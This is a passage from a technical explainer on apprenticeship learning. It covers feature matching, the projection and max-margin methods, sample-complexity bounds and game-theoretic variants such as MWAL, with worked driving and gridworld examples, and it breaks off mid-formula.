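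The guarantee depends on this mixing step. Gammelli and colleagues leave it out of their textbook version of the algorithm, which returns the best-matching single policy and treats a small margin as a sign that that policy's features match the expert's. In the road example, the margin is 0, yet all three policies are 0.707 from the expert, so their version would stop and return a poor match.

Mixing policies also lets the learner match an expert who isn't optimal for any useful reward. Suppose the expert waits 40% of the time and takes each road 30% of the time. Waiting and driving can both be optimal only if the roads are worth nothing. Once all three policies are on the list, the largest margin is 0, and only zero weights achieve it. Gammelli and colleagues describe such trivial solutions as a weakness of the method for suboptimal experts. This is a weakness if the aim is to learn the reward,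 but the learner can still match the expert by mixing the three policies in the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

### One coin toss per episode

The learner has to draw its policy once per episode, not once per step. Suppose a car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. One policy steers left until the car reaches the left lane, then stays there. The other does the same on the right. If the car draws one of the two with equal probability at the start of the episode, it leaves the middle lane after one step and never comes back. If it drew again at every step, it would spend a third of its time in the middle lane in the long run.

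A mixed policy has to remember its first draw, which makes it awkward to describe and odd to watch. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, show how to convert it into an ordinary policy, in which the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Let xⱼ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s, and let λⱼ be its probability in the mixture. In state s, the new policy takes action a with probability

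Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, b),

where b runs over all the actions. This is the share of the mixture's visits to s on which it takes action a. The new policy visits every state and takes every action as often as the mixture does, in discounted expectation, so it has the same value and the same feature expectations.

For the two lane policies, the formula gives a driver who tosses a coin in the middle lane to choose an outer lane, then stays there. The driver doesn't need to remember the toss, because the current lane shows how it came out. The conversion works for any mixed policy, including those from Abbeel and Ng's method, provided one can compute the visit counts. Computing them is easy with a table of states, but much harder when there are too many states to list.

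The mixture matches the expert only on average, and converting it doesn't change this. In any single episode, the original mixture follows one policy, which may be a bad one. For example, if an expert drives at a moderate speed and the only speed feature is average speed, a mixture of one policy that drives too slowly and another that drives too fast can match the expert perfectly.

### Why k + 1 policies are enough

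After a hundred rounds, the list holds a hundred and one policies, but the final mixture needs at most k + 1 of them. This is because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. In the plane, for example, every point inside a polygon lies inside a triangle formed by three of its corners.

If a mixture has more than k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features, the learner can always raise some of the probabilities and lower others without changing their sum or the mixture's feature expectations. It can shift the probabilities until one reaches zero, discard that policy, and repeat until at most k + 1 remain. With 15 features, 16 policies are enough.

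The theorem also saves work for a designer who would rather choose a policy by eye. The value of a mixture is an average of its members' values, so at least one member does as well as the mixture under the true reward. At least one of those k + 1 policies is therefore within ε of the expert or better, though the designer still has to recognise which one.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that doesn't need a quadratic program in each round. In place of the whole hull, the projection method keeps track of a single point μ̄, which is the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. It starts at the first policy's feature expectations. Each round then goes as follows:

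1. Set w = μ(E) − μ̄, the vector from the current point to the expert. Its length is the margin t. Stop if t ≤ ε.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), and compute its feature expectations μ′.
3. Move μ̄ to the point closest to the expert on the line through μ̄ and μ′.

Step 3 is the orthogonal projection that gives the method its name. The new point is μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where

α = (μ′ − μ̄) · (μ(E) − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖².

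The new policy scores at least as high as the expert in the direction w, so moving μ̄ a suitable distance towards the new policy's feature expectations always brings it closer to the expert's.

In the road example, the algorithm starts with the policy of waiting, at (0, 0). The vector to the expert is (0.5, 0.5), so the two roads tie for best. If the planner picks north, at (1, 0), the closest point to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.5. The vector to the expert is now (0, 0.5), so south is best, with feature expectations (0, 1). The formula gives α = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and μ̄ moves to (0.3, 0.4). The vector to the expert is then (0.2, 0.1), so north is best again.

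| Latest policy | Projection point μ̄ | Distance, projection method | Distance, max-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| North (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| South (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.224 | 0 |
| North again (1, 0) | (0.408, 0.338) | 0.186 | finished |

The two methods are identical for the first two rows. Once the list contains both roads, the max-margin method measures the expert's distance to the whole triangle. The expert lies on the triangle's edge, so that distance is zero and the method stops. The projection method keeps only one point, so it alternates between north and south and reduces the distance by less each round. The next two distances are 0.163 and 0.148, and getting within 0.01 takes more than a thousand rounds.

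The delay comes from the waiting policy, which the learner happened to start with and the expert never uses. At (0.3, 0.4), the mixture behind the projection point is 30% waiting, 30% north and 40% south. Two rounds later, waiting still makes up 22% of the mixture, because each step towards a road shrinks all the other shares in proportion without removing any. The learner could avoid the delay by running the final mixing program on its three existing policies, which gives the exact answer immediately. This requires solving the quadratic program that the method was meant to avoid, but only once instead of in every round.

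Zahavy and colleagues found that the projection method is, with small modifications, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956. That algorithm minimises a smooth convex function over a region by repeatedly finding the corner that is best for the function's current slope and moving part of the way towards it. If the function is half the squared distance to the expert, its downhill slope at μ̄ is μ(E) − μ̄, which is the projection method's weight vector. Finding the best corner then means solving the MDP for those weights. Zahavy and colleagues note that the name "projection method" is ironic, because the Frank–Wolfe algorithm was designed to avoid projecting onto the region. Abbeel and Ng's method projects only onto a line.

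The slow progress in the example is a known problem with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The algorithm converges quickly when the target lies strictly inside the region, but an expert who is optimal for some reward has feature expectations on the boundary. Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps", which reduce a bad policy's share of the mixture by moving directly away from it. At (0.3, 0.4), their rule moves away from waiting, whose share falls from 30% to 2%. The distance to the expert is then 0.100 instead of 0.186, and one more ordinary step reduces it to 0.012.

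In tests on a 5-by-5 grid for 100 rounds and a highway simulator for 50, averaged over ten runs, the version with away steps got clearly closer to the expert than the version without them. The difference grew with more computing time for planning and estimating features, as one would expect if errors in those steps had been hiding some of it.

Unlike in the road example, the learner usually has only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, which may be impossible for any policy to match exactly. A two-minute drive might contain no collisions, for instance, even if every policy has some small chance of one. The formula can then give an α above 1, which isn't a valid probability for mixing in a policy, so Zahavy and colleagues restrict α to between 0 and 1. The distance to the expert may also never fall below a very small ε, so a practical implementation needs a limit on the number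 of rounds.

Abbeel and Ng compared their two methods on the 128-by-128 grid with 64 block features, giving both the expert's exact feature expectations. On average over 40 runs of up to 30 rounds, the two converged at similar speeds, and the projection method did slightly better. This is consistent with the road example because the two methods use different weights, so their lists of policies differ after the first few rounds. With the same list, the max-margin distance could never be larger than the projection distance, because the projection point lies inside the hull.

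Each round of either method also requires solving an MDP, which usually takes far longer than finding the weights. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* reviews a later algorithm, Multiplicative Weights Apprenticeship Learning, which has the same drawback.

### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on human demonstrations, in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Three of its five actions steer it smoothly into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right, where it keeps driving parallel to the highway. The car can't brake, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The 15 features are the position and distance indicators described earlier.

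One of the two researchers drove for two minutes (1,200 time steps) in each of five styles:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** drive in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
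- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, crashing into any that are in the way.

The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, solving a simplified version of the simulator with discrete states each time, and a person then chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. For three of the styles, the published results include these figures:

| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
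|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learner | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learner | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
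| Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learner | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The values in the expert and learner rows work out to shares of time, not discounted totals. For example, the nice driver spent 718 of the 1,200 steps in the right lane, and the nasty driver spent 140 steps, or 14 seconds, in collision with another car. The weights are those that produced the chosen policy. They mostly fit the instructions, with collisions weighted negatively for the nice driver and positively for the nasty one, although the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

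The learner's features are close to the expert's in most cases. Over the six features in the table, the Euclidean distance between them is 0.006 for the middle-lane style, 0.05 for the nice style and 0.19 for the nasty style, the worst match. There, the learner hit other cars slightly more often than the expert did, but spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 47%. This gap is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee applies to the best mixture of policies and these figures are for one selected policy.

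The distances for the two right-lane styles are 0.05 and 0.04. In the nice version, the expert spent 70.58% of the time in the right lane and 29.08% off the road to the right. In the nasty version, these two figures are swapped. Two separate drives by hand are unlikely to produce exactly the same pair of figures, so one of these rows may contain an error.

The traffic is different on every run, so the learner had to respond to cars that weren't in the demonstration and couldn't have produced these results by replaying the expert's steering. But the experiment included no competing method, so it can't show whether behavioural cloning would have done as well from the same two minutes of demonstration.

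Abbeel and Ng also could not measure how much value the learner lost, because the demonstrator was following a description in words and there was no true reward to score either driver against. They report that the learner reproduced the style of driving in every case, and they posted videos of the demonstrations and the learned policies. This judgement is qualitative and somewhat favourable to the learner, because someone had already picked each policy by eye from about thirty candidates.

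## Why does the guarantee depend on the number of features and not the number of states?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature expectations μ(E). This is a list of k averages, one for each feature, whether the problem has a hundred states or a million. Building on this, Abbeel and Ng proved one theorem that limits the number of rounds the algorithm needs and another that gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. Both numbers grow with k but don't depend on the number of states.

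### The two theorems

Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and choose an accuracy ε. If the learner knows μ(E) exactly, both the max-margin and the projection method get within ε of it after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

In practice the learner has only an estimate of μ(E) from m independent demonstrations. Let δ be the acceptable probability that an unlucky sample spoils the result. The theorem on sample complexity states that if

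m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops within the number of rounds above, and its policy has a value no more than ε below the expert's. This holds for every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. The logarithm is the natural one.

The product ε(1−γ) is the allowed loss ε as a fraction of the maximum possible value. An agent that gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1−γ), so ε(1−γ) = 0.1 allows a loss of one tenth of that.

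### Why the number of demonstrations has no states in it

The proof starts with a single feature. In each demonstration, the discounted total of feature i lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying it by 1−γ gives a number between 0 and 1. The learner averages these numbers over m demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray. If m independent numbers all lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). Writing μ̂ᵢ for the estimate and μᵢ for the truth,

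P( (1−γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

The learner needs all k estimates to be good at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability that any of the k estimates is off by more than τ is therefore at most

2k exp(−2τ²m).

The union bound doesn't require the features to be independent. This matters for features that indicate which lane a car is in, because a car in the left lane can't also be in the right lane.

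The remaining step converts the largest single error into a Euclidean distance. If no estimate is off by more than ε/(2√k), the squared errors add up to at most k · ε²/(4k) = ε²/4, so the whole vector is within ε/2 of the truth. This corresponds to τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k), which makes the exponent 2τ²m equal to (1−γ)²ε²m/(2k). The probability of failure is at most δ when

2k exp( −(1−γ)²ε²m/(2k) ) ≤ δ,

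and solving for m gives the theorem's formula.

This step allows an error of up to ε/2 in the estimate of the expert's feature expectations. The learner then runs the algorithm until its policy's feature expectations are within ε/2 of the estimate, which puts them within ε of the expert's true values. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the policy's loss is at most ε.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states because the learner never estimates anything about individual states. Similarly, a random poll of a thousand voters estimates a party's share about equally well in a city and in a large country, because the error depends on the size of the sample, not the population. Here each whole demonstration corresponds to a voter, and the learner measures k features of it. The steps within a demonstration can depend on each other in any way, and the expert's policy can be arbitrarily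 complicated.

Abbeel and Ng's conference paper proves convergence in full only for estimates that some policy can match exactly. For other estimates, the paper refers to a longer version, which proves convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

### About 100,000 demonstrations

Take k = 64 features, δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1. Then

m ≥ (128/0.01) · log(128/0.05) = 12,800 × 7.85 ≈ 100,000.

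This number is the same for a grid of 16,384 cells and a grid of a million. Halving the permitted error quadruples it. Doubling the number of features raises it to about 219,000. Cutting the probability of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises it less, to about 151,000.

A larger grid can still require more data because it may need a discount factor γ closer to 1. Abbeel and Ng set γ to 0.99 on their 128-by-128 grid so that 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps, would be comparable to the grid's width. By the same reasoning, γ would be 0.999 on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. If the designer still accepts a loss of one tenth of the maximum value, the number of demonstrations doesn't change, but each must be about ten times longer. Recording 90% of the total discount weight takes about 230 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 2,300 at γ = 0.999. If the designer instead keeps the absolute loss ε fixed, the number of demonstrations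 rises a hundredfold.

On the smaller grid, 100,000 demonstrations is also more than anyone should need. If each demonstration starts in a random cell, about six start in each of the 16,384 cells, and only about 0.2% of the cells are never a starting point. A learner with that much data could look up what the expert does in almost every cell. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but the number it gives is a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect.

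### Why the number of rounds has no states in it

The limit on the number of rounds comes from a right-angled triangle. Let μ̄ be the learner's current point and d its distance from the expert's feature expectations, μ(E). The planner finds a new policy using weights that point from μ̄ towards μ(E). Under these weights, the new policy scores at least as high as the expert's, so its feature expectations, μ′, lie at least as far in that direction as μ(E). Let x be the distance from μ̄ to μ′ measured in that direction, so that x ≥ d, and let y be the perpendicular distance from μ′ to the line through μ̄ and μ(E).

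The learner then moves to the point closest to the expert on the line from μ̄ to μ′. By similar triangles, the new distance is

d · y/√(x² + y²) ≤ d · y/√(d² + y²).

The bound is largest when y is largest, and y can't exceed the size of the region that contains all feature expectations. Every entry of a feature expectations vector lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this region fits inside a k-dimensional cube with sides of 1/(1−γ). The cube's longest diagonal is D = √k/(1−γ). Each round therefore shrinks the distance by at least the factor

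D/√(D² + d²).

While the distance is above ε, this factor is at most D/√(D² + ε²). The starting distance is at most D, so the distance falls to ε after about (2D²/ε²) · log(D/ε) rounds. Substituting √k/(1−γ) for D gives Abbeel and Ng's theorem. The argument also covers the max-margin method, because that method's convex hull contains the projection point and so comes at least as close to the expert.

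In the conference paper, the lemma for this step has k/(1−γ) where the diagonal should be √k/(1−γ). The printed bound is true but loose, and using it throughout would put k² in the theorem instead of k. A later line of the same proof uses √k. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025), which proves the theorem again step by step, also uses √k.

The logarithm in the theorem is unnecessary. It appears because the proof assumes the slowest possible progress in every round, although progress is faster while the learner is still far away. Squaring and inverting the shrinkage bound gives

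1/d_new² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D².

Each round adds at least 1/D² to 1/d², so after n rounds the distance d is at most D/√n, and k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds are enough. For k = 64 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, this is 6,400 rounds, compared with about 56,000 from the original argument. Zahavy and colleagues obtained the same improvement from the standard analysis of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm.

These bounds don't depend on the number of states because they use only the size of the cube. Faster bounds also depend on the shape of the region inside it. With the away steps described earlier, Zahavy and colleagues' method reduces the squared distance by at least a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). But that constant depends on the region's "facial distance", which is the smallest gap between one of its faces and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. This distance depends on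 the transition probabilities as well as the features. Zahavy and colleagues suggest bounding it with parameters of the MDP as future work, so they don't guarantee the faster rate independently of the number of states.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) links the max-margin method to another fast variant of Frank–Wolfe, which re-optimises the whole mixture in each round. It says that Abbeel and Ng observed an advantage for the max-margin method in their experiments, but they reported a slight advantage for the projection method.

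Abbeel and Ng's proof also assumes a planner that finds an exactly optimal policy. Ambainis and Lim allow the planner's policy to fall slightly short of the optimum, and they replace ε² in the bound with ε² minus the shortfall. The last step of their proof bounds a denominator from the wrong side, but the triangle argument supports a similar conclusion. If the shortfall is at most ε²/2, the forward distance x is still at least d/2, and the number of rounds needed rises at most fourfold. This requirement is strict, since an ε of 0.1 allows a shortfall of only 0.005.

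### The gridworld test

Abbeel and Ng tested how many demonstrations the method needs in practice on their 128-by-128 grid with 64 block features. As in Ng and Russell's 5-by-5 grid, the agent moved in the four compass directions, and 30% of the time it made a random move instead. Each block had a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random weight between 0 and 1, so a typical case had about six rewarded blocks. Abbeel and Ng then scaled the weights to sum to 1 and discarded cases with fewer than two rewarded blocks. The expert followed an optimal policy from a random starting cell.

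They compared the method with three simpler learners:

- **Mimic the expert** takes the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and a random action elsewhere.
- **Stochastic block policy** uses the same action probabilities throughout a block, equal to the frequencies of the expert's actions there.
- **Majority-vote block policy** always takes the expert's most frequent action in the block.

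The number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 100,000, and the results are averages over 20 random cases. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other learners needed. The two block policies beat mimicry at first because they generalise from one cell to its neighbours, but they never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they had.

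Abbeel and Ng explain that these policies are not flexible enough. The agent has no action for standing still, so to remain in a rewarded block it has to turn back whenever it nears an edge. A policy that goes east everywhere in the block soon leaves it, unless the block lies against the grid's eastern wall. The reward is the same throughout the block, so the 64 features can describe it perfectly even though they describe the expert's policy badly.

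Mimicry has a different problem, which is that one demonstration of a few hundred steps passes through at most a few hundred of the 16,384 cells and gives the mimic no information about the rest. Abbeel and Ng's method only has to estimate how much time the expert spends in each block, and the planner then computes a route from every cell. The planner could do this because Abbeel and Ng gave it the exact transition probabilities, which none of the three simpler learners used. Some of the advantage must therefore come from this extra information and not from the linear reward model.

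In another version, they gave the algorithm a list of which blocks had a non-zero reward, but not how large the rewards were, and it needed fewer demonstrations. This is consistent with the theorem, where reducing the number of features from 64 to 6 lowers the number of demonstrations sufficient for the same accuracy from about 100,000 to about 6,600.

The conditions also favoured the method in other ways. The features were exactly right, and any error in them would have added to the possible loss. The experimenters knew the true reward, so they could identify the best policy on the algorithm's list and report its score.

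### Why so few were enough

In the experiment, a handful of demonstrations got much closer to the expert's performance than the theory guarantees for 100,000. At γ = 0.99, 100,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss of no more than 10. With six rewarded blocks whose weights sum to 1, the largest weight is typically around 0.3, so the expert's value is at most about 30. A loss of 10 could therefore be a third or more of the expert's value.

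Part of the explanation is that the proof allows all 64 estimates to be off by the maximum amount at once. This can't easily happen on the grid, where exactly one of the 64 indicators equals 1 at any time. After multiplication by 1−γ, the feature totals of each demonstration sum to 1. A short calculation then shows that the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth is at most 1/m, whatever k is. With 400 demonstrations, the typical distance is therefore at most 0.05. About 3,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the distance within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with the 100,000 that the theorem requires for the same guarantee.

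The theorem also holds for every possible set of weights, including those that put the most weight on the worst estimates, whereas the weights in the experiment were random. A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes what the learner does. For example, if the expert spends 40% of its time in a block and the learner's estimate is 30%, the planner may still send the agent to the same place.

The limit on rounds is just as loose. Abbeel and Ng's plot of the exact-information test shows both methods within 0.04 of the expert by the end of 30 rounds, with the distance multiplied by 1−γ. Even the improved bound, without the logarithm, allows 40,000 rounds to get that close. Abbeel and Ng used one demonstration in the driving experiment, where the theorem would require about 19,000 for 15 features at the same accuracy and confidence as before.

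Later work has tightened the sample bound considerably, in part by removing the factor k in front of the logarithm.

### What still grows with the number of states

The theorem on demonstrations concerns how many times the expert has to perform the task. Syed and colleagues stress that the amount of computation is a separate matter. It does depend on the number of states, because the planner has to solve an MDP in every round. One standard method, value iteration, repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In the worst case, one pass takes about |S|²|A| operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

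| | 128 × 128 grid | 1,000 × 1,000 grid |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16,384 | 1,000,000 |
| Demonstrations, 64 block features | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per pass, worst case | 1.1 billion | 4 trillion |
| Demonstrations, one feature per cell | 44 million | 3.5 billion |

The numbers of demonstrations come from the theorem with δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1. The worst-case estimate of computation is too high for a grid, because a move can reach only a few neighbouring cells. A program that skips the impossible moves needs a number of operations proportional to |S|, so a pass over the larger grid takes about 61 times as long. But the planner has to make many passes per round, over many rounds. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes this repeated planning as extremely computationally demanding in large domains, and avoids it by improving a policy directly. With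 Ambainis and Lim's quantum algorithm, the time per round grows with the square roots of k and |A| instead of with k and |A|, but it is still proportional to |S| and rises much more steeply as ε shrinks.

The learner also needs the transition probabilities, which the 2004 theorems assume are known. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) studied the case where the reward is known but the transitions are not. Their learner builds a model from a teacher's trials and runs the best policy for that model on the real system. It adds the results to its data and repeats the process until it performs about as well as the teacher.

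For a finite MDP, their proof requires a number of teacher trials proportional to |S|³|A|. On the 128-by-128 grid, this factor times its constant already exceeds 7 × 10¹⁶. This bound is surely very loose as well, but it grows with the cube of the number of states, while the bound for learning the reward doesn't grow with the number of states. Extra trials can also be dangerous. Abbeel and Ng mention that the first crash in their helicopter work happened when the rotor head broke apart in mid-air while a human pilot was exploring the helicopter's limits.

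Features can replace states here too, but only under a much stronger assumption. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a method that explores without any reward and afterwards finds a near-optimal policy for whichever reward it receives. This would suit an algorithm that tries new weights in every round. The number of samples depends on the number of features and the length of an episode, and the number of states can be infinite. However, the transition probabilities must be linear in the features. The 64 block indicators don't satisfy this, because moving east would have to lead to the same distribution of next cells from everywhere in a block. Features that represent the reward well enough may therefore fail to represent the transitions.

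The number of states can still affect how long the expert must be observed. In *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) replace the discounted total with the long-run average reward. They need a number of samples that grows only with log k, but each sample must come from the distribution of states that the expert visits in the long run. How long this takes depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the starting state hardly matters. If the mixing time is unknown, their first method simulates the expert from every state at once until all the paths have merged, so one sample takes a number of steps proportional to |S| times the mixing time. They acknowledge that this may be tedious for the expert when there are many states, and they offer a second method that needs two trajectories per round instead. Discounting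 avoids the problem because it makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

Some guarantees for apprenticeship learning do depend on the number of states. The bound in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains |S|, although the paper notes that only the states reachable within about 1/(1−γ) steps need to be counted.

Finally, k can equal the number of states. With one feature per cell, the theorem's formula gives 44 million demonstrations instead of 100,000. Syed and colleagues say that in the similar case of one feature per state-action pair, the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others.

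The 44 million is again too high, because the cell indicators are mutually exclusive and the squared error of the estimate is still about 1/m. But the number of states also affects the size of the weights. Suppose the true reward is 1 in half of the blocks and 0 in the others. With block features, 32 weights equal 1, so the weight vector has a Euclidean length of √32, or about 5.7. With cell features, 8,192 weights equal 1, and the length is about 90.5. The possible loss is this length times the distance between the feature expectations. To guarantee the same loss, the learner with cell features therefore has to get 16 times closer to the expert, which takes 256 times as many demonstrations, a factor equal to the number of cells in a block.

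## How many demonstrations are needed, by the best results since?

With 64 features and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum value, the 2004 theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations. A sharper argument under the same assumptions reduces this to about 1,570. Later results show how far the number can be reduced, and when copying the expert's actions takes less data than matching features.

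### From k to log k

Abbeel and Ng's proof keeps the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true feature expectations small, so all k features have to share the permitted error. That is stricter than necessary. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so for any two vectors of feature expectations μ and μ′,

|w · μ − w · μ′| ≤ |w₁||μ₁ − μ′₁| + … + |wₖ||μₖ − μ′ₖ| ≤ maxᵢ |μᵢ − μ′ᵢ|.

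The loss in value is never more than the largest error on any single feature. Each estimate can therefore be off by ε/2 instead of ε/(2√k). With this change, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put the probability of failure at no more than 2k exp(−(1−γ)²ε²m/2), which is at most δ when

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The learner then looks for the policy that minimizes the largest gap between its features and the estimate. The expert's policy has a gap of at most ε/2, so the best policy does too, and its features are within ε of the expert's true ones.

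For k = 64, δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the formula gives 200 × 7.85 ≈ 1,570 demonstrations. Doubling the number of features adds only 139 demonstrations. For the fifteen driving features, the number required falls from about 19,000 to about 1,280.

Syed and Schapire published a bound of this form in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), and Syed wrote out the proof in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010). Their theorem splits the permitted loss three ways to cover other errors, which raises the figure to about 14,000. They also believed, after corresponding with Abbeel, that the lower count applies to the projection method. It does if some policy matches the estimate exactly. Otherwise the projection method approaches the attainable point closest to the estimate in Euclidean distance. That point could miss the expert by more than ε on some feature, so the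 simple argument doesn't establish whether the lower count still applies.

### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire's main complaint about the 2004 method was that a learner who matches a bad expert is also bad. They recast the problem as a game between two players. The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the designer has to define each feature such that more of it is better, for instance "no collision" instead of "collision". The value of the game is

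v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(E) ].

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first. The apprentice could then respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

It can also be positive. Suppose the features are speed and clearance from other cars, γ is 0.9, and the expert's feature expectations are (4, 6). The apprentice can choose between policy A, with (8, 5), and policy B, with (5, 9). If it draws A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise, it gets about (5.86, 7.86). This is 1.86 more than the expert on each feature, so the apprentice beats the expert by 1.86 whatever the weights are. A learner that tries to match (4, 6) misses this gain.

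Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), finds such a mixture as follows:

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Scale the weights to sum to 1, find an optimal policy for them, and compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β to the power gᵢ, where gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μᵢ(E)) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 log k / n)).
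4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n rounds, then return a mixture that gives each of the n policies the same probability.

Since β is below 1, a weight shrinks most when the policy is far ahead of the expert on that feature. The remaining weight shifts to the features on which the apprentice is doing worst. In the example with n = 100, the planner picks B for the first 52 rounds, until speed has enough weight to make A the better choice. It picks A in 14 of the 100 rounds, half of A's ideal share, and the guaranteed lead over the expert is 1.42. More rounds bring that lead closer to 1.86.

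The apprentice beats the expert only because the designer has specified whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. If this is unknown for some feature, the designer can include both the feature and its negative, but Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the expert exactly on that feature. Otherwise, the opponent could put its weight on whichever of the two the apprentice does worse on than the expert.

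The choice of units also affects the result. If the designer only changes the unit of clearance to one twice as large, which halves the numbers, A's best share in the example drops from 29% to 10%. Exact feature matching doesn't have this problem, because features that match in one unit match in any other.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and hit 1.1 cars per second. The projection method's policy had the same collision rate, while MWAL's policy drove as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method's policy reproduced this behavior too, but MWAL's policy drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

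Without any expert, MWAL also produced medium speed, no collisions and no off-road driving, so the bad demonstrations added nothing visible to what the designer had already put into the features. If the expert who gave those demonstrations had wanted collisions, MWAL's policy would have failed.

### Fewer rounds, same demonstrations

The game method needs a number of rounds proportional to log k, while the projection method's limit is proportional to k. The last step of Syed's proof leaves out a factor of 4 from the rescaling in step 3, so the printed constant should be 16 times larger. With that correction, the game method has little advantage on small problems. Its limit is about the same as the projection method's improved limit at 64 features, and about eight times lower at 1,000.

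Zahavy and colleagues point out that game methods of this type can't guarantee fewer than about 1/ε² rounds. The number of rounds for their own Frank–Wolfe method with away steps grows only with log(1/ε). They also adapted the algorithm to learners that can only estimate a policy's features from simulated runs.

A faster algorithm doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed, because it reaches the estimated features sooner without making the estimate more accurate.

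### The limit for feature data

Halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations in both the 2004 bound and the log k bound. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) shows that this quadrupling is unavoidable for a learner that sees only the expert's features, as with a video that shows how a car moves but not what the driver does with the wheel.

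Their learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can try out policies in the environment. One part of the algorithm explores and improves the policy, while another adjusts the reward weights in response to the gap between the learner's features and the expert's. Both the reward and the transition probabilities must be linear in known features. Up to logarithms, the number of expert samples that suffices is

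W² / (ε(1−γ))²,

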